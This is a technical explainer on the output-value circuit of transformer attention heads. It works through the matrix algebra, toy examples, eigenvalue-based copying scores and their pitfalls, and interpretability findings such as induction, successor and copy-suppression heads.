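# The OV circuit: what an attention head writes when it attends to a token

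## What the OV circuit is and how to compute it

The OV (output-value) circuit is the part of a transformer's attention head that determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. Its counterpart, the QK (query-key) circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) introduced both circuits.

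The group was pursuing mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs from its weights, roughly as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Users and developers kept discovering unexpected behaviours in large models, some of them harmful, and understanding the mechanism might explain those and help anticipate others. GPT-3, with its 96 layers, was far too big to start with, so they trained toy attention-only transformers with zero, one or two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer, each working in 64 dimensions. They contributed a way of using the algebra to read a model's weights, and did not present the algebra itself as new.

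### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. At each position in the text, the token's vector starts the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 coordinates at each position.

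Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. They read from the residual stream at some positions and write to it at others. The source token is the one a head attends to, and the destination token is the one whose position receives the head's output. The source is always the destination token itself or an earlier one. In an ordinary transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer follows the heads and applies a nonlinear function to each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts each position's vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, giving probabilities for the next token.

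Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers mainly because they had made little progress in understanding them. They called this a major weakness, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their equations also omit biases and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before it enters each layer.

### From the value vector to the OV matrix

Take a single head, and write x_j for the residual vector at position j. The usual description of what the head does has three steps. It computes a value vector for every source position:

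    v_j = W_V x_j

In GPT-2 small the value matrix W_V compresses 768 coordinates to 64. For each destination i the head then takes a weighted sum of these value vectors:

    r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

The weight A_ij is the share of its attention that destination i gives to source j, and the shares for one destination sum to one. The whole grid of weights is the attention pattern, A. Last, the output matrix W_O expands the 64 coordinates back to 768, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at the destination:

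    h_i = W_O r_i

Substituting each step into the next gives

    h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The regrouping works because A_ij is a single number, so it can move past a matrix. It separates the head into two operations. The attention pattern A acts only across positions, while the product W_O W_V acts only on the contents of each vector, in the same way at every position. Elhage and colleagues write this as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, where the tensor product ⊗ means that A acts on positions and W_O W_V acts on vectors. The product W_O W_V is the OV matrix, W_OV.

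The product W_OV is a better object of study than W_V or W_O alone. Rotating the 64 value coordinates in W_V and undoing the rotation in W_O leaves W_OV and the head's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates of a value vector have no fixed meaning.

To get a head's W_O from a real model, you usually have to extract it from a larger matrix. Standard implementations stack the result vectors of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. This gives the same answer as splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result vector by its block, and summing the products, so each head's W_O is its block. TransformerLens, an open-source library for this kind of work, stores the blocks separately.

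### From residual vectors to logits

W_OV on its own is hard to read. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) puts the difficulty bluntly: a researcher can plot an attention pattern and look at it, whereas the value vector is dense and nothing ties its coordinates to anything a person could name. *Legible-by-Construction* responds by redesigning the architecture. The 2021 approach leaves the model alone and extends the matrix at both ends until it meets things that do have names:

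    full OV circuit = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Read from right to left, this expression looks up a token's embedding, passes it through the head, and scores the output against every token in the vocabulary. The result is a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table, where the entry in row k and column j is the amount the head adds to the logit of token k when it attends only to token j.

Papers do not always make clear whether they mean the bare OV matrix or the full OV circuit. The bare matrix maps residual vectors to residual vectors, and it describes a head at any depth because every head receives residual vectors. The full circuit also assumes that the source vector is still the raw token embedding and that the head's output goes straight to the unembedding. Both assumptions hold in a one-layer attention-only model, ignoring normalisation. In a deeper model, earlier components have already added to the source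 vector and later ones may transform the output, so the full circuit describes one of many paths through the model.

The 2021 toy models add positional information only when computing queries and keys, so the values don't contain it. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, so its heads apply W_OV to that vector as well as to the token's embedding. The token-by-token table omits the position vector's contribution.

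### A three-token example

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published companion exercises in which the reader writes a head's weights by hand, as a check that understanding reaches down to individual parameters. A smaller case of the same sort fits on a few lines. Let the vocabulary be A, B and C, with two-dimensional embeddings:

    A = (1, 0)    B = (0, 1)    C = (1, 1)

The head has one internal dimension. W_V is the row (1, −1) and W_O is the column (1, −1). W_U is the transpose of W_E, so a token's logit is the dot product of its embedding with the final vector.

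Suppose the head attends only to A. The value is 1×1 + (−1)×0 = 1. Multiplying by W_O gives the output vector (1, −1). Its dot products with the three embeddings are 1, −1 and 0, so attending to A raises the logit of A by one, lowers that of B by one and leaves C alone. For B the value is −1 and every sign flips. For C the value is 1 − 1 = 0, and the head writes nothing at all. Together these results fill in the full OV circuit:

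| Change in the logit of | attending to A | attending to B | attending to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial attention scales a token's column. Attention of 0.6 on A adds (0.6, −0.6, 0). If the other 0.4 falls on C, it adds nothing, so A's contribution is the head's total. If the other 0.4 falls on B, it adds (−0.4, 0.4, 0), which reduces the total to (0.2, −0.2, 0).

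The column for C is exactly zero because this head reads only the difference between a vector's two coordinates, and C's coordinates are equal. The head therefore writes nothing from C, however strongly it attends to it. This is why an attention pattern alone is poor evidence of what a head contributes.

### Two orders of multiplication

The formulas so far treat vectors as columns and put matrices on their left, as do the 2021 paper, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Many later works treat vectors as rows and put matrices on their right, including the TransformerLens code, *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

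| | Column vectors | Row vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | W_V x | x W_V |
| OV matrix | W_O W_V | W_V W_O |
| Full OV circuit | W_U W_O W_V W_E | W_E W_V W_O W_U |
| Shape of W_V in GPT-2 small | 64 × 768 | 768 × 64 |
| Each source token has its own | column | row |

The two conventions describe the same head, and transposing one table gives the other. The usual mistake is to take a matrix from row-vector code and read down its columns, which swaps the token attended to with the token whose logit changes. This error would not show up in the three-token table because that table is symmetric, which a trained head's table generally isn't.

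### Size and rank

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, storing the full circuit for one head would take roughly 10 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry.

Yet the table contains much less independent information than its size suggests. Everything the head moves passes through the value vector, so neither the table nor the bare OV matrix can have a rank (the number of independent directions in its output) greater than the head dimension, often 64. In GPT-2 small, a head therefore ignores at least 704 of the 768 dimensions of the source vector, just as the toy head ignored C. *Paying Attention to Facts* lets the value dimension differ from the query-key dimension and finds that a model's capacity depends more on the value dimension.

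Low rank also reduces the computation needed. Multiplying W_U by W_O gives a 50,257 × 64 matrix, and multiplying W_V by W_E gives a 64 × 50,257 matrix. Together they hold about 6.4 million numbers, or 26 megabytes, and determine the whole table. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* stores the two factors separately because, according to its documentation, multiplying them out is slow and can use a lot of GPU memory. The full product is seldom needed. To see what attending to one token does, an analyst can pass that token's embedding through W_V, W_O and W_U in turn and sort the resulting 50,257 logit changes. Summary measures such as eigenvalues can also be computed directly from the factors.

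### Why the two circuits come apart

Adding up all the routes from tokens to logits in a one-layer attention-only model gives

    logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

Here t_j is a list of zeros with a one in the place of the token at position j, and h runs over the heads. The first term is the direct path, from embedding straight to unembedding. It depends only on the current token, so it can supply only statistics about adjacent pairs, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term is an attention weight multiplied by a column of some head's full OV circuit.

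The only nonlinearity in this formula is in the attention weights, which come from a softmax over scores. The QK circuit computes these scores by comparing the destination's vector with those of the possible sources. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which we run the model once, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. They are the sum of a separate contribution from each source token, and the OV circuits and the direct path determine these contributions. The result extends to attention-only models with more layers because a chain of linear maps is still linear, though the number of paths grows.

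Freezing the attention patterns is a device for analysis. Replacing a word in the actual prompt would also change those patterns, so the frozen model can't be used alone to predict what the real model would do with the new text. But for a given amount of attention, a source token's effect on the logits still doesn't depend on which destination token attends to it.

A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that illustrates the separation between the QK and OV circuits. The article analyses the head in terms of features (recognisable properties that a model represents internally) instead of tokens. On the QK side, the head matches line endings loosely, by sound, so when a line ends in an "ee" sound, the head attends to a newline that followed an earlier "ee" sound. But its main OV interaction takes in a newline and promotes a newline, just as it would in a head that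 matched identical tokens.

### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

The QK and OV circuits share the source token, so together they describe a pattern over three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. It consists of a source token, a later destination token, and the token that comes next. In one example from their models, when the current token is "K", the QK circuit directs attention back to an earlier "Israel", and the OV circuit raises the logit of "nes", on the way to spelling "Knesset". To find such patterns, they fixed a source token, then listed the destination tokens with the largest QK entries and the next tokens with the largest OV entries for that source.

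The QK scores in such a list need careful interpretation because softmax makes all the tokens in the context compete for attention. A strong skip-trigram can have almost no effect when another token in the prompt scores higher. Scores also can't be compared across destination tokens, because adding the same amount to every score for one destination leaves its attention unchanged. The OV entries have neither problem, though the effect of each is proportional to the attention its source token receives.

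The split also produces errors. A head has no separate entry for each combination of three tokens. It has one number for source and destination, and another for source and next token, and it multiplies them. Suppose a head helps to predict both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". With invented numbers, let "in" give "keep" 0.5 of its attention and "at" give it 0.4, and let the OV entries for "keep" be 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

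| Next token | after "keep ... in" | after "keep ... at" |
|---|---|---|
| mind | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| bay | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The head also boosts "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", and no other choice of numbers would avoid this. Attention weights are never negative, so raising both correct phrases requires all four numbers to be positive, which makes all four products positive. Here the head even raises "mind" more than "bay" after "at". Another part of the model has to correct that, for instance the direct path, which can raise "bay" whenever the current token is "at". A second head could also handle one of the phrases, instead of whatever else it might have done.

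Elhage and colleagues call these crossings "bugs" and found them very common in the expanded weights of their one-layer models. They thought the tradeoff was probably worthwhile for the model overall, but did not measure how much the bugs reduce its accuracy.

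## Testing whether a head copies the tokens it attends to

A head copies when attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Copying was the most common behaviour in Anthropic's one-layer models, and it is easier to test for than other functions because the same token is both input and output. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to build a score intended to identify copying heads without reading billions of table entries.

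### What the eigenvalues mean

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. The full OV circuit maps tokens to logits over the same vocabulary, so each of its eigenvectors has one weight per token. If λ is positive, passing that weighted mix of tokens through the head raises the logits in the same proportions.

Very roughly, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a set of tokens that raise one another's probability, such as plural words, or one word in several capitalisations. Most eigenvectors also contain negative weights, so it is better to picture two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words. Attending to a member of one group raises the probability of that group's tokens and lowers the probability of the other's.

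If the eigenvalue is negative, attending to tokens in the group lowers the group's logits instead. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates and scales vectors. In the smallest example, attending to token A raises B's logit by one, attending to B lowers A's logit by one, and neither token affects its own logit. The eigenvalues are i and −i.

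### Computing the copying score

Nobody needs to find the eigenvalues of a 50,257 × 50,257 matrix. Write the full OV circuit as a product AB, with A = W_U W_O and B = W_V W_E. If ABv = λv and λ is not zero, multiplying both sides by B gives

    BA(Bv) = λ(Bv)

Bv cannot be zero, since λv would then be zero too. So λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, and the same argument works in reverse. All the nonzero eigenvalues of the full circuit are therefore in

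    BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O

which for GPT-2 small is 64 × 64. An eigenvector w of this small matrix also gives back the token weights, as W_U W_O w.

For a whole model the procedure is:

1. Fold the learned scales of layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. For first-layer heads, the normalisation itself can be applied to each embedding in advance.
2. Subtract the average row of W_U from every row. Adding the same amount to all logits changes no probability, and without this step such an addition can look like copying.
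3. Compute W_E W_U once. It is 768 × 768 in GPT-2 small, and every head uses the same one.
4. For each head, multiply by W_V on the left and W_O on the right, and find the eigenvalues of the result.
5. Compute the copying score:

        copying score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score runs from −1 to 1. The imaginary parts of each complex pair cancel in the numerator but add to the denominator, so rotation pulls the score towards zero. The score weights eigenvalues by magnitude, so it isn't exactly the fraction that are positive, as some papers describe it. If all the eigenvalues are real, a score of 0.6 means that positive ones make up 80% of the total magnitude. A matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so mixing up row and column conventions doesn't change the score, though it does change the eigenvectors.

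The score needs a baseline, and random matrices provide one. Large matrices with independent Gaussian entries have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so their score is near zero. This result doesn't strictly apply to the OV circuit, which is a product of several matrices, but Elhage and colleagues found a similar eigenvalue distribution in their randomly initialised models. An analyst can repeat the comparison using random weights with the same shapes as the head's. The comparison matters most when the head dimension is small, because a few eigenvalues can all be positive by chance.

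The three-token head from the previous section is the extreme case. Its W_V W_E is the row (1, −1, 0) and its W_U W_O is the column (1, −1, 0), so the small matrix is the single number 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The corresponding eigenvector is A minus B, and the score is 2/2 = 1, even though the head writes nothing when it attends to C. Zero eigenvalues add nothing to either sum, so a head can get a perfect score while ignoring much of the vocabulary. A head with one internal dimension has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so its score can only be 1 or −1, or undefined (0/0) if it has none.

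### Copying heads and induction heads

In the 2021 one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as significantly copying, and reading the largest table entries by hand suggested the same. The QK circuits mostly directed these heads to tokens that could plausibly come next. A word that has appeared once therefore becomes more likely to appear again where it would fit, which gives even a one-layer model a crude way to use its context.

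Two-layer models contain a more capable kind of head, the induction head. If the text has included "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also carries information about "Mrs". The induction head, in the second layer, attends to positions where this information matches the current token and copies the token there. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occur together in ordinary text.

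This account makes two predictions about the weights. The head's OV circuit should copy. The part of its QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should favour matching tokens. That second matrix,

    W_E^T W_QK W_OV(previous-token head) W_E

with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, also relates tokens to tokens, so the same eigenvalue score applies, and positive values indicate a preference for matches. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by its two scores. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive.

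"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" raises an objection to its own test. The heads were first selected because their connection to an earlier head was unusually strong, and the test then examined that same connection. The paper answers that the selection ignored sign. It measured strength with a matrix norm, which is equally large for a matrix that favours matches and one that avoids them, and it didn't require the OV circuits to be positive either. A software error distorted the strength measurements, but the answer still holds because the mistaken quantity was also a norm. The heads also behaved as predicted on repeated sequences of random tokens, a check that doesn't depend on eigenvalues.

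Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, moved to larger models, where many layers and MLPs make eigenvalue analysis much harder. They instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and scored copying from each head's observed output. In small attention-only models, where they could compute both, this behavioural score correlated well with the eigenvalue score. In a replication included in the same article, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. These heads' OV circuits copied tokens, with some looser matching between tokens of similar meaning.

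### A perfect score without copying

Take a vocabulary of two tokens and suppose the full OV circuit is

    M = | −1  −3 |
        |  2   4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1. But the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2.

The cause is that the eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are far from perpendicular. They point only about 11 degrees apart. To build the first token out of them, you have to take one and subtract twice the other:

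    (1, 0) = (3, −2) − 2 × (1, −1)

M leaves the first piece unchanged and doubles the second, giving (3, −2) − 4 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2). Neither piece reverses direction, because both eigenvalues are positive, but doubling the subtracted piece changes the first entry of the result from 1 to −1. Elhage and colleagues warned of such cases. They wrote that positive eigenvalues show that a matrix copies "on average", and that they are strong evidence of copying but not proof.

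Nemecek (2023), in *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads*, went further, inferring from real, positive eigenvalues that the OV matrix is symmetric positive definite. A symmetric matrix equals its own transpose, and a positive definite one gives x^T M x > 0 for every nonzero x. The matrix above is not symmetric, because its off-diagonal entries are −3 and 2, and it is not positive definite, because x = (1, 0) gives −1. An actual head's bare OV matrix can't be positive definite, because its low rank means that it sends many nonzero vectors to zero.

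A result about QK matrices suggests that the failure is typical. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) examined 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found that the symmetric part of every head's QK form had equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. He also proved that this follows from low rank, for almost any choice of weights, when the head dimension is at most half the embedding dimension. The proof requires only that the matrix be a product of two thin matrices, so it also applies to W_O W_V. Even if a GPT-2 small head had a copying score of 1, its symmetric part would, in general, have 64 negative eigenvalues.

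So it matters which matrix an analyst tests. On O'Desky's result, nearly every head has negative eigenvalues in the symmetric part of its QK form, although earlier work had suggested that they explained why one GPT-2 head suppressed itself. The copying score uses the eigenvalues of the original matrix, not those of its symmetric part. Routines written for symmetric matrices, such as NumPy's *eigh*, read only half the entries and return wrong values here without warning.

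### The diagonal and top-k tests

Two other tests read copying from the table more directly. The diagonal of the full OV circuit lists each token's effect on its own logit. The top-k test asks how often a token raises itself more than any other token, or is at least among the k it raises most, which leaves room for variants with a different capital or a leading space. On the two small examples the tests disagree:

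| Test | Three-token head | Two-by-two matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Copying score | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal entries | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 4 |
| Tokens that raise themselves most | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

The diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum, the trace of the matrix, which is 2 for the first example and 3 for the second. The numerator of the copying score is therefore the total, over the vocabulary, of how much the head raises each token's own logit when it attends to that token. This total can be positive even if the head lowers the logits of some tokens when it attends to them.

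The copying score takes almost no compute, so it suits a first pass over every head in a model. The diagonal comes next because it shows which tokens a head copies, and it needs only one 64-term dot product per token. Raw entries favour tokens with long embedding or unembedding vectors, so it helps to divide by those lengths before comparing tokens. A claim that a head reproduces exact tokens needs the top-k test, which is slower because it uses whole columns of the table. A random sample of a few thousand source tokens is usually enough.

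The diagonal can show how heads divide the vocabulary between them, which a single score per head would not reveal. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the two heads of a small list-sorting model first copied partly overlapping sets of numbers. Later in training, they split the vocabulary, with each head copying numbers from its own contiguous regions.

### Copying a property instead of a token

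In models slightly larger than those in the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. For example, a head that attends to "he" or "him" might raise both of those tokens by one and lower "she" and "her" by one, and do the opposite when it attends to "she" or "her". Over these four tokens, its only nonzero eigenvalue is 4 and its score is 1. But attending to "he" raises "he" and "him" equally, so the head's output doesn't indicate which of the two the model should write.

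A high copying score with a poor top-1 result is a sign of this kind of head. The analyst can then check whether the tokens with the largest positive and negative weights in the leading eigenvectors form two recognisable groups. Other cases of copying don't appear on the diagonal at all, because the source token and the promoted token are different entries in the vocabulary. For example, tokenisers often keep " Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" without one. Some of the one-layer heads copy the word by attending from "R" back to " Ralph" and raising the logit of "alph".

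*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses causal and attention-based scores in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b to separate induction heads that copy tokens from those that copy concepts.

### Scores in later work

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, applied the copying score to the full OV circuits of GPT-2 small. They paired it with a matching score, taken from attention on repeated random tokens, and expected an induction head to have a large matching score and a positive copying score. Neither score alone is enough to identify an induction head. They later ablated heads to test their importance, but chose the heads by how closely their attention resembled a model of human recall, so the ablation doesn't validate the copying score.

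*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* used a much smaller model, with one layer and two heads. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one, and the model has to produce the other. The full OV circuits scored 1 for the first head and 0.55 for the second. The paper also reports a score of −0.65 for the second head's QK circuit, but that score describes where the head attends rather than what it writes.

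Each of these heads has only four internal dimensions, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The paper also projected the heads' outputs onto the sum and difference of the two name embeddings. The first head's output lay closest to the sum, so it promotes both names. The second head's output lay closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one, though it also had some component along the sum. Adding the two outputs favours the correct name. A one-head version of the model also raised each name's own logit, but it attended to both names about equally and gave each a probability of roughly 50%, so copying alone was not enough to pick out the correct name.

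In a 24-head character-level transformer trained in 2026 on Nietzsche's writings, one head has a copying score of 0.615 on its full OV circuit, and the next highest score is 0.35. On a few hand-written prompts, this head attended to characters that had followed earlier occurrences of the current character, as an induction head does. The diagonal of its OV circuit had instead suggested that it pairs up quotation marks, because the quotation mark had the largest entry after correction for vector lengths.

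The same trained head's bracket entries show that a head can score well without copying every token. Attending to "(" raises the logits of both "(" and ")", but attending to ")" lowers the logit of ")". In the test prompts, the head attended to the latest bracket whether or not it still needed closing, so it doesn't follow a rule for closing brackets, although the OV table alone would have suggested one.

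### Negative eigenvalues and deletion

In the full OV circuit, negative eigenvalues mean that a head lowers the logits of tokens it attends to, as copy-suppression heads do. In the bare OV matrix, W_O W_V, they can mean that the head shrinks, removes or reverses a component already in the residual stream. Suppose a head attends entirely to its own position, where the residual stream contains cv, and v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1. The head adds −cv, which removes the component. An eigenvalue of −0.5 would halve it, and −2 would reverse it. Layer normalisation rescales what the head reads, so these exact thresholds don't apply to real models.

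Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads delete information from the residual stream. These heads had large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V and attended mainly to the present token. They suggested that such heads do "memory management", clearing space in the stream for later layers to use. Space should be scarce, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. W_O W_V alone is the right matrix to examine here, because the deleted information may lie in directions that neither the embedding nor the unembedding uses much. But negative eigenvalues and attention to the present token are also consistent with other explanations, and Elhage and colleagues noted that a head might delete information only under certain conditions.

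Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found deletion in a running four-layer transformer with MLPs. They used projections instead of eigenvalues, computing a·b / ‖b‖² to measure the proportion of an earlier component's output b present in a later vector a. The output of one first-layer head stayed almost fully present until the third layer's attention heads acted, and then nearly vanished. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of about 91% of the output across 300 text samples.

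To test whether the six heads were responding to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the earlier head's output from the six heads' value inputs. The proportion of that output remaining after the layer rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads reading it. This is much stronger evidence of deletion than a negative eigenvalue, although it concerns one head in one model.

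It also shows a risk in reading any head through the unembedding. On a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", the erased head's output appeared to favour "bottom" over "top", but it appeared to do so just as strongly when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text.

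## Reading other functions from the matrix and checking them

A head that doesn't copy may still consistently map the tokens it attends to onto related ones, such as a country to its capital or a number to the next number. To test for this with the full OV circuit, the analyst lists pairs of tokens that have the relation and checks whether attending to the first token of each pair raises the logit of the second. In a model with MLP layers, the result depends on which vector represents the source token and on how the calculation treats layer normalisation and biases. These choices differ between papers, so their scores aren't always comparable.

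### Raw or effective embedding

For heads after the first layer, the usual substitute for the raw embedding is the effective embedding. The analyst passes a token's embedding through the first MLP layer by itself, with no attention to other tokens, and uses the output:

    effective OV circuit = W_U W_O W_V MLP_0(W_E)

The case for this is strongest in GPT-2 small, which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Its direct path from tokens to logits is therefore a symmetric table, so "Barack" adds as much to the logit of "Obama" as "Obama" adds to the logit of "Barack". Some early layer has to break that symmetry, and the first MLP layer seems to do it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on 3,000 documents,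 from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers did at least as well on average without the raw embedding.

The better choice of input may differ between models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) used the effective embedding in five models but left it out in Llama-3.1 70B, where results were better without it. Choosing the input that gives better results tends to make a method look better than it is, so it is safer to report results with both.

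For a head deep in the model, even the effective embedding only roughly approximates the residual vector the head reads, because many layers have added to the stream since. While studying a head's attention, McDougall and colleagues tried a closer approximation. They ran the model with each token attending only to itself and to the marker that begins the text, then took the residual vector just before the head. When they kept only the part of the head's key input that lay along the effective embedding, its attention to important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21. With the closer approximation, the median drop was 0.06. An analyst could also use this vector as input to the OV matrix.

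### Layer normalisation and biases

Layer normalisation's learned scales, learned biases and subtraction of the mean can all be folded into the neighbouring matrices, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* has functions for this. That leaves only the division by the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, which multiplies the whole vector by one positive number. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) justifies ignoring normalisation on the grounds that it changes the size of an update but not its direction.

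That argument applies to rankings within a source token's column. Multiplying every entry in the column by the same positive factor leaves the ten largest entries the same. The argument doesn't apply to comparisons of size between columns, because each source vector has its own divisor. It also doesn't apply to the step through the first MLP layer, which is nonlinear, so the embedding needs the normalisation that precedes that layer, as Elhelo and Geva apply it. The final divisor depends on everything in the residual stream, including the other heads' contributions. To measure logit changes on an actual prompt, an analyst can hold this divisor at its value from the normal run.

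The value bias has a simple effect. Attention weights for one destination sum to one, so

    Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j + b_V) = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j + b_V

The head adds W_O b_V to its output whichever tokens it attends to. This constant cancels when an analyst compares two source tokens, but it can put the same few tokens near the top of the head's output on every prompt. A test that compares a weight-based score with the head's outputs when the model runs should therefore include the bias in both or in neither. Elhelo and Geva included it only in the outputs, so part of any disagreement between the two may come from the bias.

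### Value weights that several heads share

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. In Llama-3.1 8B, each layer has 32 heads in groups of four. Each head has its own output matrix, so its OV matrix is its own W_O times the group's W_V.

Heads in a group therefore read the same directions of the source vector and can differ only in what they write from them. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group of a Llama-3.1 model often carry out the same relation, or that one promotes what another suppresses. Four heads from one group that pass a test are thus weaker evidence than four passing heads with separate value matrices.

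### Name movers and successor heads

Early on, researchers used these methods to test a few heads that other experiments had already identified. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends "John gave a drink to". Three heads in the later layers contributed most directly to the correct answer, "Mary", and gave that name 0.59 of their attention on average. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads and asked whether they would copy any name.

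They took the residual vector at each name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. Their copy score, which is unrelated to the eigenvalue-based copying score, is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the correct name's logit. With the sign of their OV matrices reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

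In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for a different function, raising the next item in an ordered list such as numbers, days, months or letters. They studied models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if its effective OV circuit raises "Tuesday" more than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. The test compares "Tuesday" only with the other days, so a head could pass even if it raises thousands of unrelated tokens more.

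Gould and colleagues then examined the effect of the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of training text. They replaced its direct contribution to the logits with an average and recorded where the model's predictions got worse. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. In other cases, the head completed acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", or favoured a later item in a list that was not the next one. Another 28.7% fitted none of their categories. The preference for later items is also visible in the weights, but a test built from ordered lists could not have revealed the acronym completion.

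### Copy suppression in one head

McDougall and colleagues tried to explain everything that one head, L10H7 in GPT-2 small, does. It is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

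The effective OV circuit supports this reading. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head pushes down most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". To test this on real text, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. They collected pairs of source and destination tokens where the head placed more than 10% of the destination's attention on the source. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source was among the ten most suppressed tokens.

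In 42% of the pairs, the source token was in the bottom ten but another token ranked below it. That token was usually closely related to the source token, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". So the head suppresses a word along with its variants.

None of this shows how much of the head's work copy suppression accounts for. McDougall and colleagues measured that with an ablation that deletes everything except the proposed mechanism. It has two parts:

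- The OV part takes the vector that the head writes from each source token and keeps only its component along that token's unembedding vector, and only if the component is negative. If the vector is (−3, 2) and the unembedding points along (1, 0), what survives is (−3, 0). If the vector is (3, 2), nothing survives.
- The QK part keeps the contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly at the destination. It replaces all the others with their averages.

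They compared the resulting predictions with the normal model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The baseline was to replace the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

    effect preserved = 1 − (divergence after partial ablation) / (divergence after full ablation)

The OV part alone preserved 81.1% of the head's effect, the QK part alone 95.2%, and both together 76.9%. Most of the unexplained effect is therefore on the OV side. This fits the evidence about related words, since projecting onto "prisons" keeps only some of what the head writes against "prison".

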